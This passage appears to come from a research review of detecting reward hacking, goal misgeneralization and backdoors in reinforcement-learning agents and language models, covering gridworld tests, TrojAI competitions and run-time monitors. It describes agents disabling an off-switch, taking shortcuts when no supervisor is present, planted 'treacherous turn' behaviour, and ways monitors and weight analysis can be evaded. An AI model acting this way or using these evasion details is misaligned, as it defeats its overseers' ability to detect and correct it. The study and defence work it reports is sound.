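| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID, no political cost | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

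The figures are ROC-AUC scores, and every detector performs close to chance on at least one task. The mean distances score poorly on the ramp task in which larger networks park the car, which is the study's most striking failure. One likely difficulty is that distance from the trusted policy does not measure harm. The trusted policy is only moderately good, so a better policy will also differ from it.

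The sets of policies are also small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make only 21 pairs, so the score of 0.81 means that the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors score 0.82 on that same task, the same as a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

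### What followed

Much of the later work with these environments has focused on preventing reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, rather than detecting it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused the traffic, COVID and glucose environments. Their definition of reward hacking provides a fixed standard for calling a policy bad, which Polynomaly's labels lack. They start from a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if training on that proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. A disappointing policy that still earns more true reward than the human-driving model is therefore not reward hacking.

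The definition also suggests penalising the new policy for visiting situations in very different proportions from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this improved the true reward in all their environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst true reward that the known correlation allows.

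*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes several detectors. One compares the proxy reward an agent collects with its performance on the true objective. That is an easier problem than Polynomaly, where the detector has no access to the true reward. Another looks for anomalies in the reward signal, such as sudden jumps, so it might miss a parked car that earns a steady, high reward.

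### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) already used one reward to train agents and another to grade them. Its environments are boards of at most 10 by 10 squares. Each has a visible reward, R, which trains the agent, and a hidden performance score, R*, which measures what the designer wants. The two differ in what Leike and colleagues call specification problems. In robustness problems they are the same, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a lava lake whose edges move between training and testing.

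In the boat race, for instance, the agent should sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. If it steps back and forth on a single arrow, it gains 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, or 50 points in a 100-step episode. Sailing around the track earns the same, so R does not distinguish between the two behaviours, while R* counts only progress around the track. On another board, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can enter a square that puts a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered.

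Two further boards test side effects and supervision. On one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. On the other, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. This second board comes close to planting a backdoor, because the reward changes with something the agent can observe, and the supervisor's absence is the trigger.

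Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. On all four of these boards, agents trained with either algorithm learned to collect a high visible reward while scoring poorly on R*. They went back and forth on the arrow, stayed under the bucket, ignored what happened to the box and took the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

### The same wrong reward, two different agents

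A fifth board shows why the tester can't infer the agent's goal from its reward. The agent has to cross a square that, half the time, freezes it for the rest of the episode. This interruption represents a person switching a robot off. A button off the direct route disables the mechanism. The designer wants the agent to leave the button alone, so R* counts only the reward from episodes without an interruption.

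Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route past the button takes 12. The expected visible rewards are

direct route: ½ (50 − 8) + ½ (−100) = −29

route past the button: 50 − 12 = 38

Under R, the wrong reward, pressing the button therefore earns 67 points more than taking the direct route. Under R*, the direct route is better, earning 42 points compared with 38 for pressing the button. A2C learned to press the button, as expected from R, but Rainbow, trained on the same board with the same reward, learned to ignore it.

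The difference comes from how Rainbow learns. It estimates the value of each action in each square, assuming it will take the best available actions afterwards. When an interruption occurs, the environment replaces the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", which leads nowhere. Leike and colleagues made Rainbow learn from the move that was carried out. The lost time therefore lowered its estimate for "up" but not for "left", because every "left" in its records had moved it towards the goal. In effect, Rainbow valued the direct route at 42, as though interruptions never happened, and chose it over the 38 available via the button. The researchers note that this result depends on which of the two moves Rainbow learns from.

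To label the agents correctly, a tester has to watch which ones go to the button. Labelling them by reward would mark both as faulty, which is wrong for Rainbow.

A low hidden score also does not prove that an agent has learned a wrong goal. When the lava lake changed shape between training and testing, A2C and Rainbow averaged −78.5 and −72.5 points. They ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, which suggests a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

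### Language-model agents on the same boards

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the boards to text and gave them to four language models from 2025. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the objective, the rewards or any safety rule. Without training on the boards, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 visible points and 13.4 hidden points on the board with the supervisor. In the boat race it settled into the back-and-forth loop, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned nearly the maximum hidden score.

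The same Qwen model also did very well on the interruption board, with a hidden score of 41.3. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. After the environment shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. It earned credit under R* for leaving the button alone, even though it had misunderstood the task.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both measures, with no gap between them. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 visible points in the boat race and about zero hidden points. The researchers also tried finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied output, but none of these removed the problem on the boards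 where they were tested. The models found the loop early and never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce full laps.

Even a correct reward can teach the wrong behaviour. On an island board where R and R* are identical, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ends the episode and stops the loss of one point per step, so it scores better than wandering without finding the goal. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but its other runs were less reliable.

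*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also puts language-model agents on five of the boards and adds text versions of the same traps, set in ordinary software work such as a database migration. The agents must work out what is unsafe from a one-bit warning.

### Training where two goals look the same

The second method leaves the reward correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided enemies skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the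 end of the level.

The agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end, where the coin always was. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall, fell once the agent had passed through, and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different proxies. An internals-based monitor that read the critic would identify the wall as the agent's goal and wrongly predict that the agent would stop there.

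Keys and Chests, another of their environments, uses a proxy that is useful but incomplete. The agent collects keys and earns a reward only when it opens a chest, which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

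### How rare the telling levels can be

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within only the last 20% of the level during training also taught the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose theorem about the corner-seeking mouse appeared earlier, measured how many such levels it takes. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. They trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others on mixtures containing between one in 100,000 and one in ten, then measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels. A low return on these levels, combined with a high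 return on ordinary levels and a high score for the proxy goal, indicates a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

With ordinary random sampling of levels, the mouse kept running to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A version of Keys and Chests needed about the same share. In a third task, where the cheese normally sits on a dish, 1% was enough. These thresholds and the 2% for CoinRun don't yield a general rule for how ambiguous training must be to plant a wrong goal, so a tester has to measure it for each environment.

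Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that focus on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the corner task, these methods produced cheese-seeking mice when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. A tester could use such mice as the clean agents in a testbed, since they come from the same mixture of levels as the faulty ones. But a monitor might then learn to recognise the training method instead of the goal. In Keys and Chests, one of the methods did worse than random sampling because its estimate of the available reward was wrong.

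In the corner task, neither "seeks the corner" nor "seeks the cheese" describes many of the mice well. The researchers took one maze, moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, and recorded how well a trained mouse did. Mice trained with a higher proportion of distinguishing levels succeeded at more positions, but within a range of proportions they found the cheese in some places and ignored it in others.

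### One goal after another

A tester could also retrain a finished agent on a new goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to the old goal. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then had a second stage of training with a different object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Another 190 agents trained with a distracting object in the maze.

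The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. From these choices they gave each object a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the clear-cut cases among the rest. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between most of these objects during training.

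An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a different object still favoured blue things and diamonds more than an agent that had never been trained on the diamond. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young built a small mathematical model of this process. In a simplified version, the agent gives each colour and shape a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the goal's features equally until the goal is worth a fixed amount, say 2. An agent trained on a red diamond ends with red = 1 and diamond = 1. If it then trains on a red cross, which is already worth 1 because it is red, training adds 0.5 to each of the cross's features. The agent ends with red = 1.5, cross = 0.5 and diamond still at 1. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would tend to choose the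 diamond, although its latest training rewarded only crosses.

The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It predicted an agent's preferred object from its training history alone in about 88% of clear-cut cases. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages fitted almost as well, so the order mattered less than this example might suggest. Each agent came from a single training run, so the study does not show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

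### Why the label is less certain

A backdoor is fairly easy to verify because the tester chose the trigger and the response. With a wrong goal, the tester chose only the reward and the training levels. Many goals may fit these equally well, and a behavioural test can distinguish only the goals the tester thought to compare.

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned "go to yellow things" rather than "go to lines". In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that when the software shrank images before passing them to the agent, lines became invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the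 gem partly because it could see the gem more often than the line.

They corrected this in a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sequence of mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many switched to it, while others stayed with the gem. This is probably because of how screens encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. Neither "yellow" nor "line" describes what it learned. The training recipe alone does not determine which channel an agent will use.

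Measuring an agent's preference requires a baseline for how often it reaches an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in the maze and found that an agent heading for the yellow line stepped on the object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated an 80% choice rate as a full preference. Without that correction, a tester might conclude that an agent with a single goal had mixed goals. Langosco and colleagues used the same idea in CoinRun and found that their agents collected the coin slightly more often than agents that couldn't see it would have. Even in this standard example of a wrong goal, the agents may therefore still weakly pursue the right one. Reading the goal from the agent's activations might settle such cases, and a later section discusses this approach.

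The tester would also have to check every agent separately. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester who examined ten of the 512 and gave the rest the same label would have had about a 2% chance of finding that agent.

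## Blind competitions to sort clean agents from backdoored ones

Backdoored agents are easier to label than agents with wrong goals, so they suit large blind tests. TrojAI ran four such tests on reinforcement-learning agents between July 2023 and October 2024, one each for LavaWorld, Randomized LavaWorld, Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, while a separate test team trained the agents, kept the answers and scored the results.

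### How the rounds worked

Each round had a published, labelled training set and two hidden sets, a test set and a holdout set, which the test team kept on its own server. The test team used the test set for scoring and the holdout set to check whether competitors had tuned their detectors to the test agents. LavaWorld had 238 agents in each of the three sets, Colorful Memory had 48 and Safety Gymnasium had 80. Randomized LavaWorld had 222 agents in the training set and 296 in each hidden set.

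Each team uploaded its detector as a single file containing all the software it needed. The server ran the file on the hidden agents, which the teams never received, in a virtual machine with no network connection. For each agent, the detector had to return a probability that the agent was backdoored, and the server posted the detector's score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the agents to the teams would have let people solve cases by hand, whereas the programme wanted an automatic test. Teams could submit about once every 12 hours. An official entry also had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of similar agents.

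The organisers varied how much labelled data the teams had. Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, announced that the Randomized LavaWorld round would open with a single example agent. More would follow once scores stopped improving, and the leaderboard would record which release was available when each submission was made. The organisers used such restrictions to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of agent from very little data.

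Some of the hidden agents are now public. NIST lists the Colorful Memory test set as available and includes the Randomized LavaWorld holdout set in its catalogue. Researchers can use these agents to compare new detectors with old ones, but can no longer use them for blind tests.

### The scores

Reese and colleagues analysed submissions to the last three rounds. The table gives each team's mean ROC-AUC, with the number of submissions in brackets. It uses the team names from the leaderboard, where several groups also entered as partnerships.

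| Team | Randomized LavaWorld | Colorful Memory | Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-GIFT | 0.961 (1) | 0.964 (7) | – |
| Perspecta | 0.999 (6) | – | – |
| Perspecta-IUB | – | 0.923 (7) | 0.999 (1) |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 0.999 (5) | 0.981 (1) | 0.983 (1) |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 0.979 (4) | 0.955 (1) | 0.960 (1) |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.975 (3) | 0.950 (1) | 0.932 (5) |
| All submissions analysed | 0.989 (19) | 0.947 (17) | 0.950 (8) |
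| Mean cross-entropy | 0.300 | 0.391 | 0.294 |
| Hidden test agents | 296 | 48 | 80 |

These averages leave out weak submissions. To be included, a submission needed a ROC-AUC of about 0.85 or more, a cross-entropy below 0.5, and results for more than half of the agents. The analysts set this bar to learn which agents a good detector gets wrong. The averages therefore don't show how many attempts failed. Teams with many qualifying submissions also count for more in the averages. Two teams supplied 14 of the 17 in Colorful Memory.

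A detector can do much better under one of the two scoring rules than under the other. On Randomized LavaWorld, Perspecta and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers both averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.999, but their mean cross-entropies were 0.448 and 0.128. A detector that gave every backdoored agent a 0.64 probability of being backdoored and every clean agent 0.36 would have a perfect ROC-AUC and a cross-entropy of 0.45. Guessing 0.5 every time gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and TrojAI's target in its earlier rounds was half of that, 0.345. Perspecta's submissions ranked the agents almost perfectly but would on average have missed that target.

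### How precise the scores are

The average of 0.947 on Colorful Memory comes from only 48 agents. If half of them had a backdoor, they form 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of a backdoored agent and a clean one. If the pairs were independent, a detector with this score would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.02. But each agent appears in 24 pairs, so one unusual agent affects all 24.

A standard approximation takes this into account. Write A for the ROC-AUC, m for the number of backdoored agents and n for the number of clean ones. The variance of the score is then roughly

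[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random backdoored agents both outscore the same clean one, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one backdoored agent outscores two random clean ones. With A = 0.947 and m = n = 24, the variance is 0.00116, so the standard error is 0.034 and the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.034, or about 0.07. A detector with this score on these agents might have a true ROC-AUC anywhere from about 0.88 to nearly 1.

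The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.05 for Safety Gymnasium and 0.01 for Randomized LavaWorld, again assuming that half the agents were backdoored. Averaging 17 submissions doesn't remove the error in Colorful Memory, because all 17 were tested on the same 48 agents.

The scores don't establish that backdoors in agents with memory are harder to find. The averages for Colorful Memory and Randomized LavaWorld differ by 0.042, and moving a single backdoored agent from the top of the Colorful Memory ranking to the bottom would lower the score by the same amount (1/24).

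### A much lower score on language models

In the language-model round of October 2024, no detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6 on the 136 hidden models. The margin of sampling error would be about 0.1, too small to explain such poor results. Cross-entropies were above 1.0, worse than guessing a probability of 0.5 for every model, so the detectors must have been confidently wrong about some models.

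Six months earlier, two teams had achieved a perfect ROC-AUC on language models, although that round had only 12 hidden models. Reese and colleagues explain that those backdoors were easy to find because each model had learned a fixed phrase and a fixed response so thoroughly that the first word was often enough to bring out the rest. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, completed the phrase when given only "mercury". A detector could find the backdoor by looking for text that the model continued with unusual certainty.

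The test team then used backdoors that changed the meaning of a response without dictating its exact wording. One model answered a question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to it. The advertisements were not limited to the training examples, so there was no single response for a detector to recover.

The October round also provided only 11 labelled models for training, compared with 48 to 238 in the final training sets for the reinforcement-learning rounds, and its networks were far larger. Any of these differences could explain much of the drop. High scores on small agents with many labelled examples are therefore a poor guide to performance on large networks with few examples and varied planted behaviour.

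### Jacobians: what an agent is sensitive to

In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Acharya, Zhou and colleagues at SRI International and Boston University did not know the trigger, so they looked for differences in how clean and backdoored agents respond to ordinary observations. They used these differences to build one of the competition's most successful detectors.

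The method starts by collecting observations from clean episodes. For each observation, it calculates how much each output of the agent would change if each input changed slightly. The outputs are the scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities, together with the agent's estimate of future reward. If zᵢ is an output and xⱼ is an input, the quantity is the derivative

Jᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ / ∂xⱼ

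The full table of derivatives is called the Jacobian. A LavaWorld agent has 147 inputs and four outputs (three action scores and one reward estimate), so its Jacobian has 4 × 147 = 588 entries for each observation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one input measures how strongly the square ahead resembles lava. In a clean agent, raising that input by 0.1 lowers the score for "go forward" by 0.3, so the derivative is −3. In a backdoored agent, the same change lowers the score by only 0.02, so the derivative is −0.2. Both agents might still turn away from the lava because "turn left" has a higher score in each, so comparing their actions would miss a difference that the Jacobian shows clearly.

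Reese and colleagues show an example in which a clean and a backdoored agent face the same lava. Some inputs count against moving towards the lava in the clean agent, but none do in the backdoored one. The proposed explanation is that training with a reward for entering lava has distorted the backdoored agent's estimate of what lava leads to, even when the trigger is absent.

The detector looks for such patterns automatically. It flattens the Jacobians from many observations into lists of numbers and adds the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the agent is. An agent that gives its three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, while one that gives each a third has an entropy of 1.10. A second neural network, trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored, uses these numbers to estimate the probability of a backdoor.

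This second network uses a design called DeepSets, so its output does not depend on the order of the observations. It processes each observation in the same way, pools the results and classifies the agent from the pooled values. Without this property, the classifier would need more labelled examples to learn that shuffling the observations changes nothing about the agent.

The method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld when the researchers sampled enough clean observations over long episodes. On an early release of Randomized LavaWorld, it reached 0.98 without tuning for the new environment. SRI's best leaderboard scores later rounded to 1.00 in both rounds. The untuned result is more informative because the trigger had changed from altered input numbers to a cross of lava squares, so a classifier that recognised only LavaWorld's trigger would have had little useful information.

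Acharya and colleagues also found that the method worked on agents with modified network designs. However, the two lava environments it transferred between are fairly similar. Both are gridworlds in which the planted behaviour is to enter lava. A distorted response to lava would be a useful sign of a backdoor in both rounds, but it might not help detect a Colorful Memory agent that goes to the wrong object.

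### Reading the weights without running the agent

Other detectors used only the agent's weights, on the theory that training a backdoor into a network leaves statistical traces in them. In a simple version from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a program calculates summary figures for each block of weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. It can also calculate singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of figures are typical of backdoored agents.

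Summary figures such as the mean and the maximum don't depend on the order of a network's weights, so they avoid a problem with comparing networks weight by weight. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing the agent's behaviour. Two agents trained from different random starting points can therefore behave similarly with their weights in quite different places.

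ICSI's detector scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld. It took about 10 minutes to evaluate all agents in the first round and 17 minutes in the second. An SRI detector that used histograms of each layer's weights scored 0.98 on LavaWorld, slightly below the Jacobian method.

A more direct approach treats the weights themselves as evidence. If t is the list of an agent's weights, the detector estimates the probability of a backdoor as

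1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

where training sets b and the list of coefficients w. A large positive coefficient means that a high value of the corresponding weight points towards a backdoor. Since a network can have millions of weights, the method first keeps the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored training agents. It then keeps the 1,000 individual weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5. Some versions sort the weights within each block by size, so that the order of the neurons no longer matters.

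All seven versions of this detector scored 0.99 or 1.00 on LavaWorld. On Randomized LavaWorld they scored between 0.81 and 0.89, and sorting the weights didn't improve the best result.

Reese and colleagues argue that a large network doing a simple task has more spare capacity in which a backdoor can hide. The agents' file sizes fit this explanation. Based on the total size of each collection, agents average about 0.3 megabytes in LavaWorld and 69 megabytes in Randomized LavaWorld. But the trigger and the training procedure also changed between the two rounds, so size may not be the cause.

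### Overfitting to the labelled agents

Choosing 1,000 weights from a very large number risks overfitting, in which a detector learns chance patterns in its training set. If a million weights unrelated to backdoors were measured in 222 agents, half of them backdoored, about a thousand would have a ROC-AUC above 0.63 or below 0.37 by luck alone. A detector built from those thousand would look promising on the training agents but do no better than guessing on new ones.

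TrojAI's test team looked for overfitting in rounds that used image classifiers. For the February 2021 round, it ran the teams' detectors on the training set and the hidden test and holdout sets, and compared scores across successive submissions. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but improved enough on the hidden ones to meet the round's target. SRI's last submission showed a similar trade-off.

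Repeated submissions could also have let a team fit its detector to the test set without seeing it, by making small changes and keeping whatever improved its score. Scores would then have been much better on the test set than on the holdout set, but there was no such gap in the cases examined.

A detector can also be too specialised without being overfitted in this sense. The test team ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from the other two. One group's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's February 2021 detectors also did well on their own round's models but poorly on the earlier ones. Some February 2021 detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers worked well on both their own round's models and the August ones, and reasonably well on the December ones.

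The hidden sets in a round come from the same process as its training set, with the same environment and kinds of trigger. A high test score therefore rules out simple memorisation, but not specialisation to that environment and those kinds of trigger. Among the reinforcement-learning results, the Jacobian detector's performance on Randomized LavaWorld is the closest to a test across rounds.

### Which agents the detectors got wrong

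Reese and colleagues trained a decision tree for each qualifying detector to find out what made an agent hard to classify. Each tree, a flow chart of simple questions, used an agent's settings and test results to predict how the detector would do on that agent. The researchers then calculated how much each setting contributed to the tree's predictions.

In Colorful Memory, detectors were less accurate on agents that did their ordinary task well. Accuracy was 85% for agents with an average clean reward of at least 0.915 and 95% for the rest, though the second group had only eight agents. Accuracy was 77% for agents with no trigger pattern recorded at the far end of the corridor and 92% for the others. It also varied with the design of the reward-estimating critic, from 82% for one of the two designs to 92% for the other.

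Detectors also often misjudged the agents with four particular patterns of wall colours. Only five of the 17 detectors were right about one of these agents, and nine or ten were right about each of the other three. But each pattern belonged to a single agent, so something else about those agents could have caused the errors.

The researchers also concluded that agents which carried out the planted behaviour more reliably were harder to classify. But they compared 24 agents that had a 100% success rate with 24 that did not, and the testers had kept a backdoored agent in this environment only if it succeeded every time. The two groups are therefore probably just the backdoored agents and the clean ones. If so, the detectors missed 15% of the backdoored agents and raised false alarms on 11% of the clean ones.

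In Safety Gymnasium, detectors correctly classified 84% of the deeper networks and 95% of the shallower ones. They were right about 85% of the narrower networks, which have fewer neurons in each layer, and 94% of the wider ones. Accuracy also varied with the position of the second escorting block in the trigger, from 82% for some positions to 95% for others. As in Colorful Memory, agents that succeeded more often at the ordinary task were harder to classify.

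These differences are less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The margins match a calculation that treats all 640 verdicts in Safety Gymnasium as independent, but the verdicts came from eight detectors judging the same 80 agents, and one team wrote five of the detectors. Under that calculation, the 10-point gap between deeper and shallower networks has a margin of about 5 points. If the detectors had always agreed, each agent would effectively count once and the margin would be about 13 points. The real margin is probably in between, so the effect of depth is plausible but not firmly established.

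For Randomized LavaWorld, the decision trees reproduced the detectors' behaviour too poorly to support any conclusion, with an F1 score of 53%, compared with 97% for Colorful Memory and 100% for Safety Gymnasium. Even the high scores show only that the trees fit the detectors' results on these agents, not that changing a network's depth, for instance, would cause a detector to miss a backdoor.

### What training on labelled backdoors can establish

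The competition showed that a dormant backdoor can leave traces that a program can detect. Detectors found most of the backdoored agents without being given the trigger, even though those agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones. This would be useful to a buyer who receives agents from a known production process and has labelled examples from it.

A classifier can use any difference between the backdoored and clean agents, including side effects of learning a second task or of discarding agents that failed to learn the backdoor, so the scores do not show whether it detected the backdoor itself. An informative control would be a set of clean agents that encountered the trigger equally often in training but always earned the ordinary reward.

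The labels also limit what a detector can learn to recognise. An agent that runs to the corner of a maze instead of the cheese has no trigger and no second task, and none of the training sets contained such an agent. A detector would still give it a score, but the competition provides no reason to trust that score. A buyer with a single agent from a stranger has a similar problem. The buyer would have to train a collection of clean and backdoored agents for the same environment and guess what kind of backdoor to plant.

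An alarm from one of these detectors is also hard to confirm. Reese and colleagues point out that weight analysis gives only a probability, whereas methods that reconstruct a trigger give engineers something to test. They add that an attacker who knows about weight analysis can alter the weights to avoid it.

TrojAI's test team tried to obtain a more natural kind of fault. It built simple environments that rewarded an agent for behaving well while an observer was present and misbehaving later, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Ordinary training never produced this behaviour, but the team easily planted it by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples.

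## Laboratory tests of monitors that watch an agent as it acts

Someone who has downloaded a single agent has no labelled collection like TrojAI's to learn from, but can watch it act and step in if something looks wrong. Most monitors of this kind use runs in a clean environment to establish what is normal, then raise an alarm when the agent departs from that.

### Filtering the agent's input

One run-time defence tries to remove the trigger before it reaches the policy, without raising an alarm. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues published it in 2022, and Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explains how it works. The defender collects observations from clean runs and calculates the directions in which they vary most, which together form a "safe subspace". A program then projects each new observation onto this subspace, keeping the part that those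 directions can reproduce and discarding the rest.

Suppose an observation has three numbers, and in clean play the first two vary while the third is always 0. The safe subspace then contains every observation of the form (a, b, 0). If a trigger changes (4, 7, 0) to (4, 7, 9), the projection restores (4, 7, 0). But if the trigger is the rare combination (9, 1, 0), the projection leaves it unchanged. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

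Vyas and colleagues tested that assumption in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock tiles out of a wall. The usual trigger in such experiments is a small white square in the corner of the screen, but theirs was a missing tile in the wall. Tiles go missing throughout a normal game, although the researchers say the game's rules would not produce this particular gap. With about 21,000 clean observations, the filter removed the white square, and the agent scored at least as well as it did without a trigger. The filter did not remove the missing-tile trigger, even with more observations.

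Changing the size of the subspace didn't help much either. Scores rose slightly when it had more than 25,000 dimensions. But if the agent received the usual stack of four 84-by-84 images, each observation has only 28,224 numbers, so a filter that keeps 25,000 dimensions discards very little. The filter also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

Filtering can also damage ordinary observations. Chen, Guo and colleagues applied the same defence to backdoored Breakout agents in *BIRD* (2023). The average score without a trigger fell from 298 to 142, while the score with a trigger rose from 8 to 140, less than half the original 298. Their version of the backdoor was different, and they may have used fewer clean observations, so this doesn't contradict the better result for the white square. But a user who doesn't know whether an agent has a backdoor would risk such a loss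 with no benefit if there is none.

### Activations with the trigger in view

Because a filter on the observations had failed to catch the missing tile, Vyas and colleagues turned to the network's activations. They used Ashcraft and Karra's lava gridworld, with the cross of lava as the trigger, and trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames each. When the cross appeared, the backdoored agent received a reward of +1 for entering lava and −1 for heading to the goal. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without a cross.

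The part of the network that chooses actions has 256 neurons. The researchers ran the backdoored agent through 1,000 episodes in which the goal came into view and 1,000 in which the cross did. This gave them 3,682 steps with the goal in view and 3,219 with the cross in view. Some neurons stayed near zero when the agent could see the goal and took widely scattered values when it could see the cross, while others hardly changed.

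Nearly every neuron passed a standard statistical test for a difference between the two sets of steps. Vyas suggests this may be because the samples were large enough for the test to pick up tiny differences. The comparison also has a more basic weakness, because the cross is made of lava and the goal is a green square. Any network that has learned to avoid lava and seek the goal should respond differently to them, with or without a backdoor.

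### Counting neurons outside their usual range

The researchers next built a detector that is a better test, because it is calibrated on whole clean episodes, which include plenty of ordinary lava. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 such episodes, or about 50,000 steps. For each neuron they set a low and a high cut-off, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its clean activations. The detector counts the neurons whose activations fall outside these cut-offs and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold.

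With those cut-offs, each neuron is out of range on 4% of clean steps. An average clean step therefore has 64 × 0.04 ≈ 2.6 neurons out of range, and some have many more because neurons tend to respond together. If the cross typically pushed 20 neurons out of range, a threshold of 10 would catch it without flagging most clean steps.

The researchers tried nine pairs of cut-offs, each with 80 thresholds. The best of these 720 settings, which used the 2% and 98% cut-offs, caught 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones. That pair of cut-offs had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 across all thresholds, and the other eight pairs had 0.97 or 0.98. Vyas later named the detector Neural Watchdog and released it as an open-source tool. The thesis describes the experiment more fully but does not test the detector in another environment. Its Atari experiments deal with new attacks and with Bharti and colleagues'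 filter.

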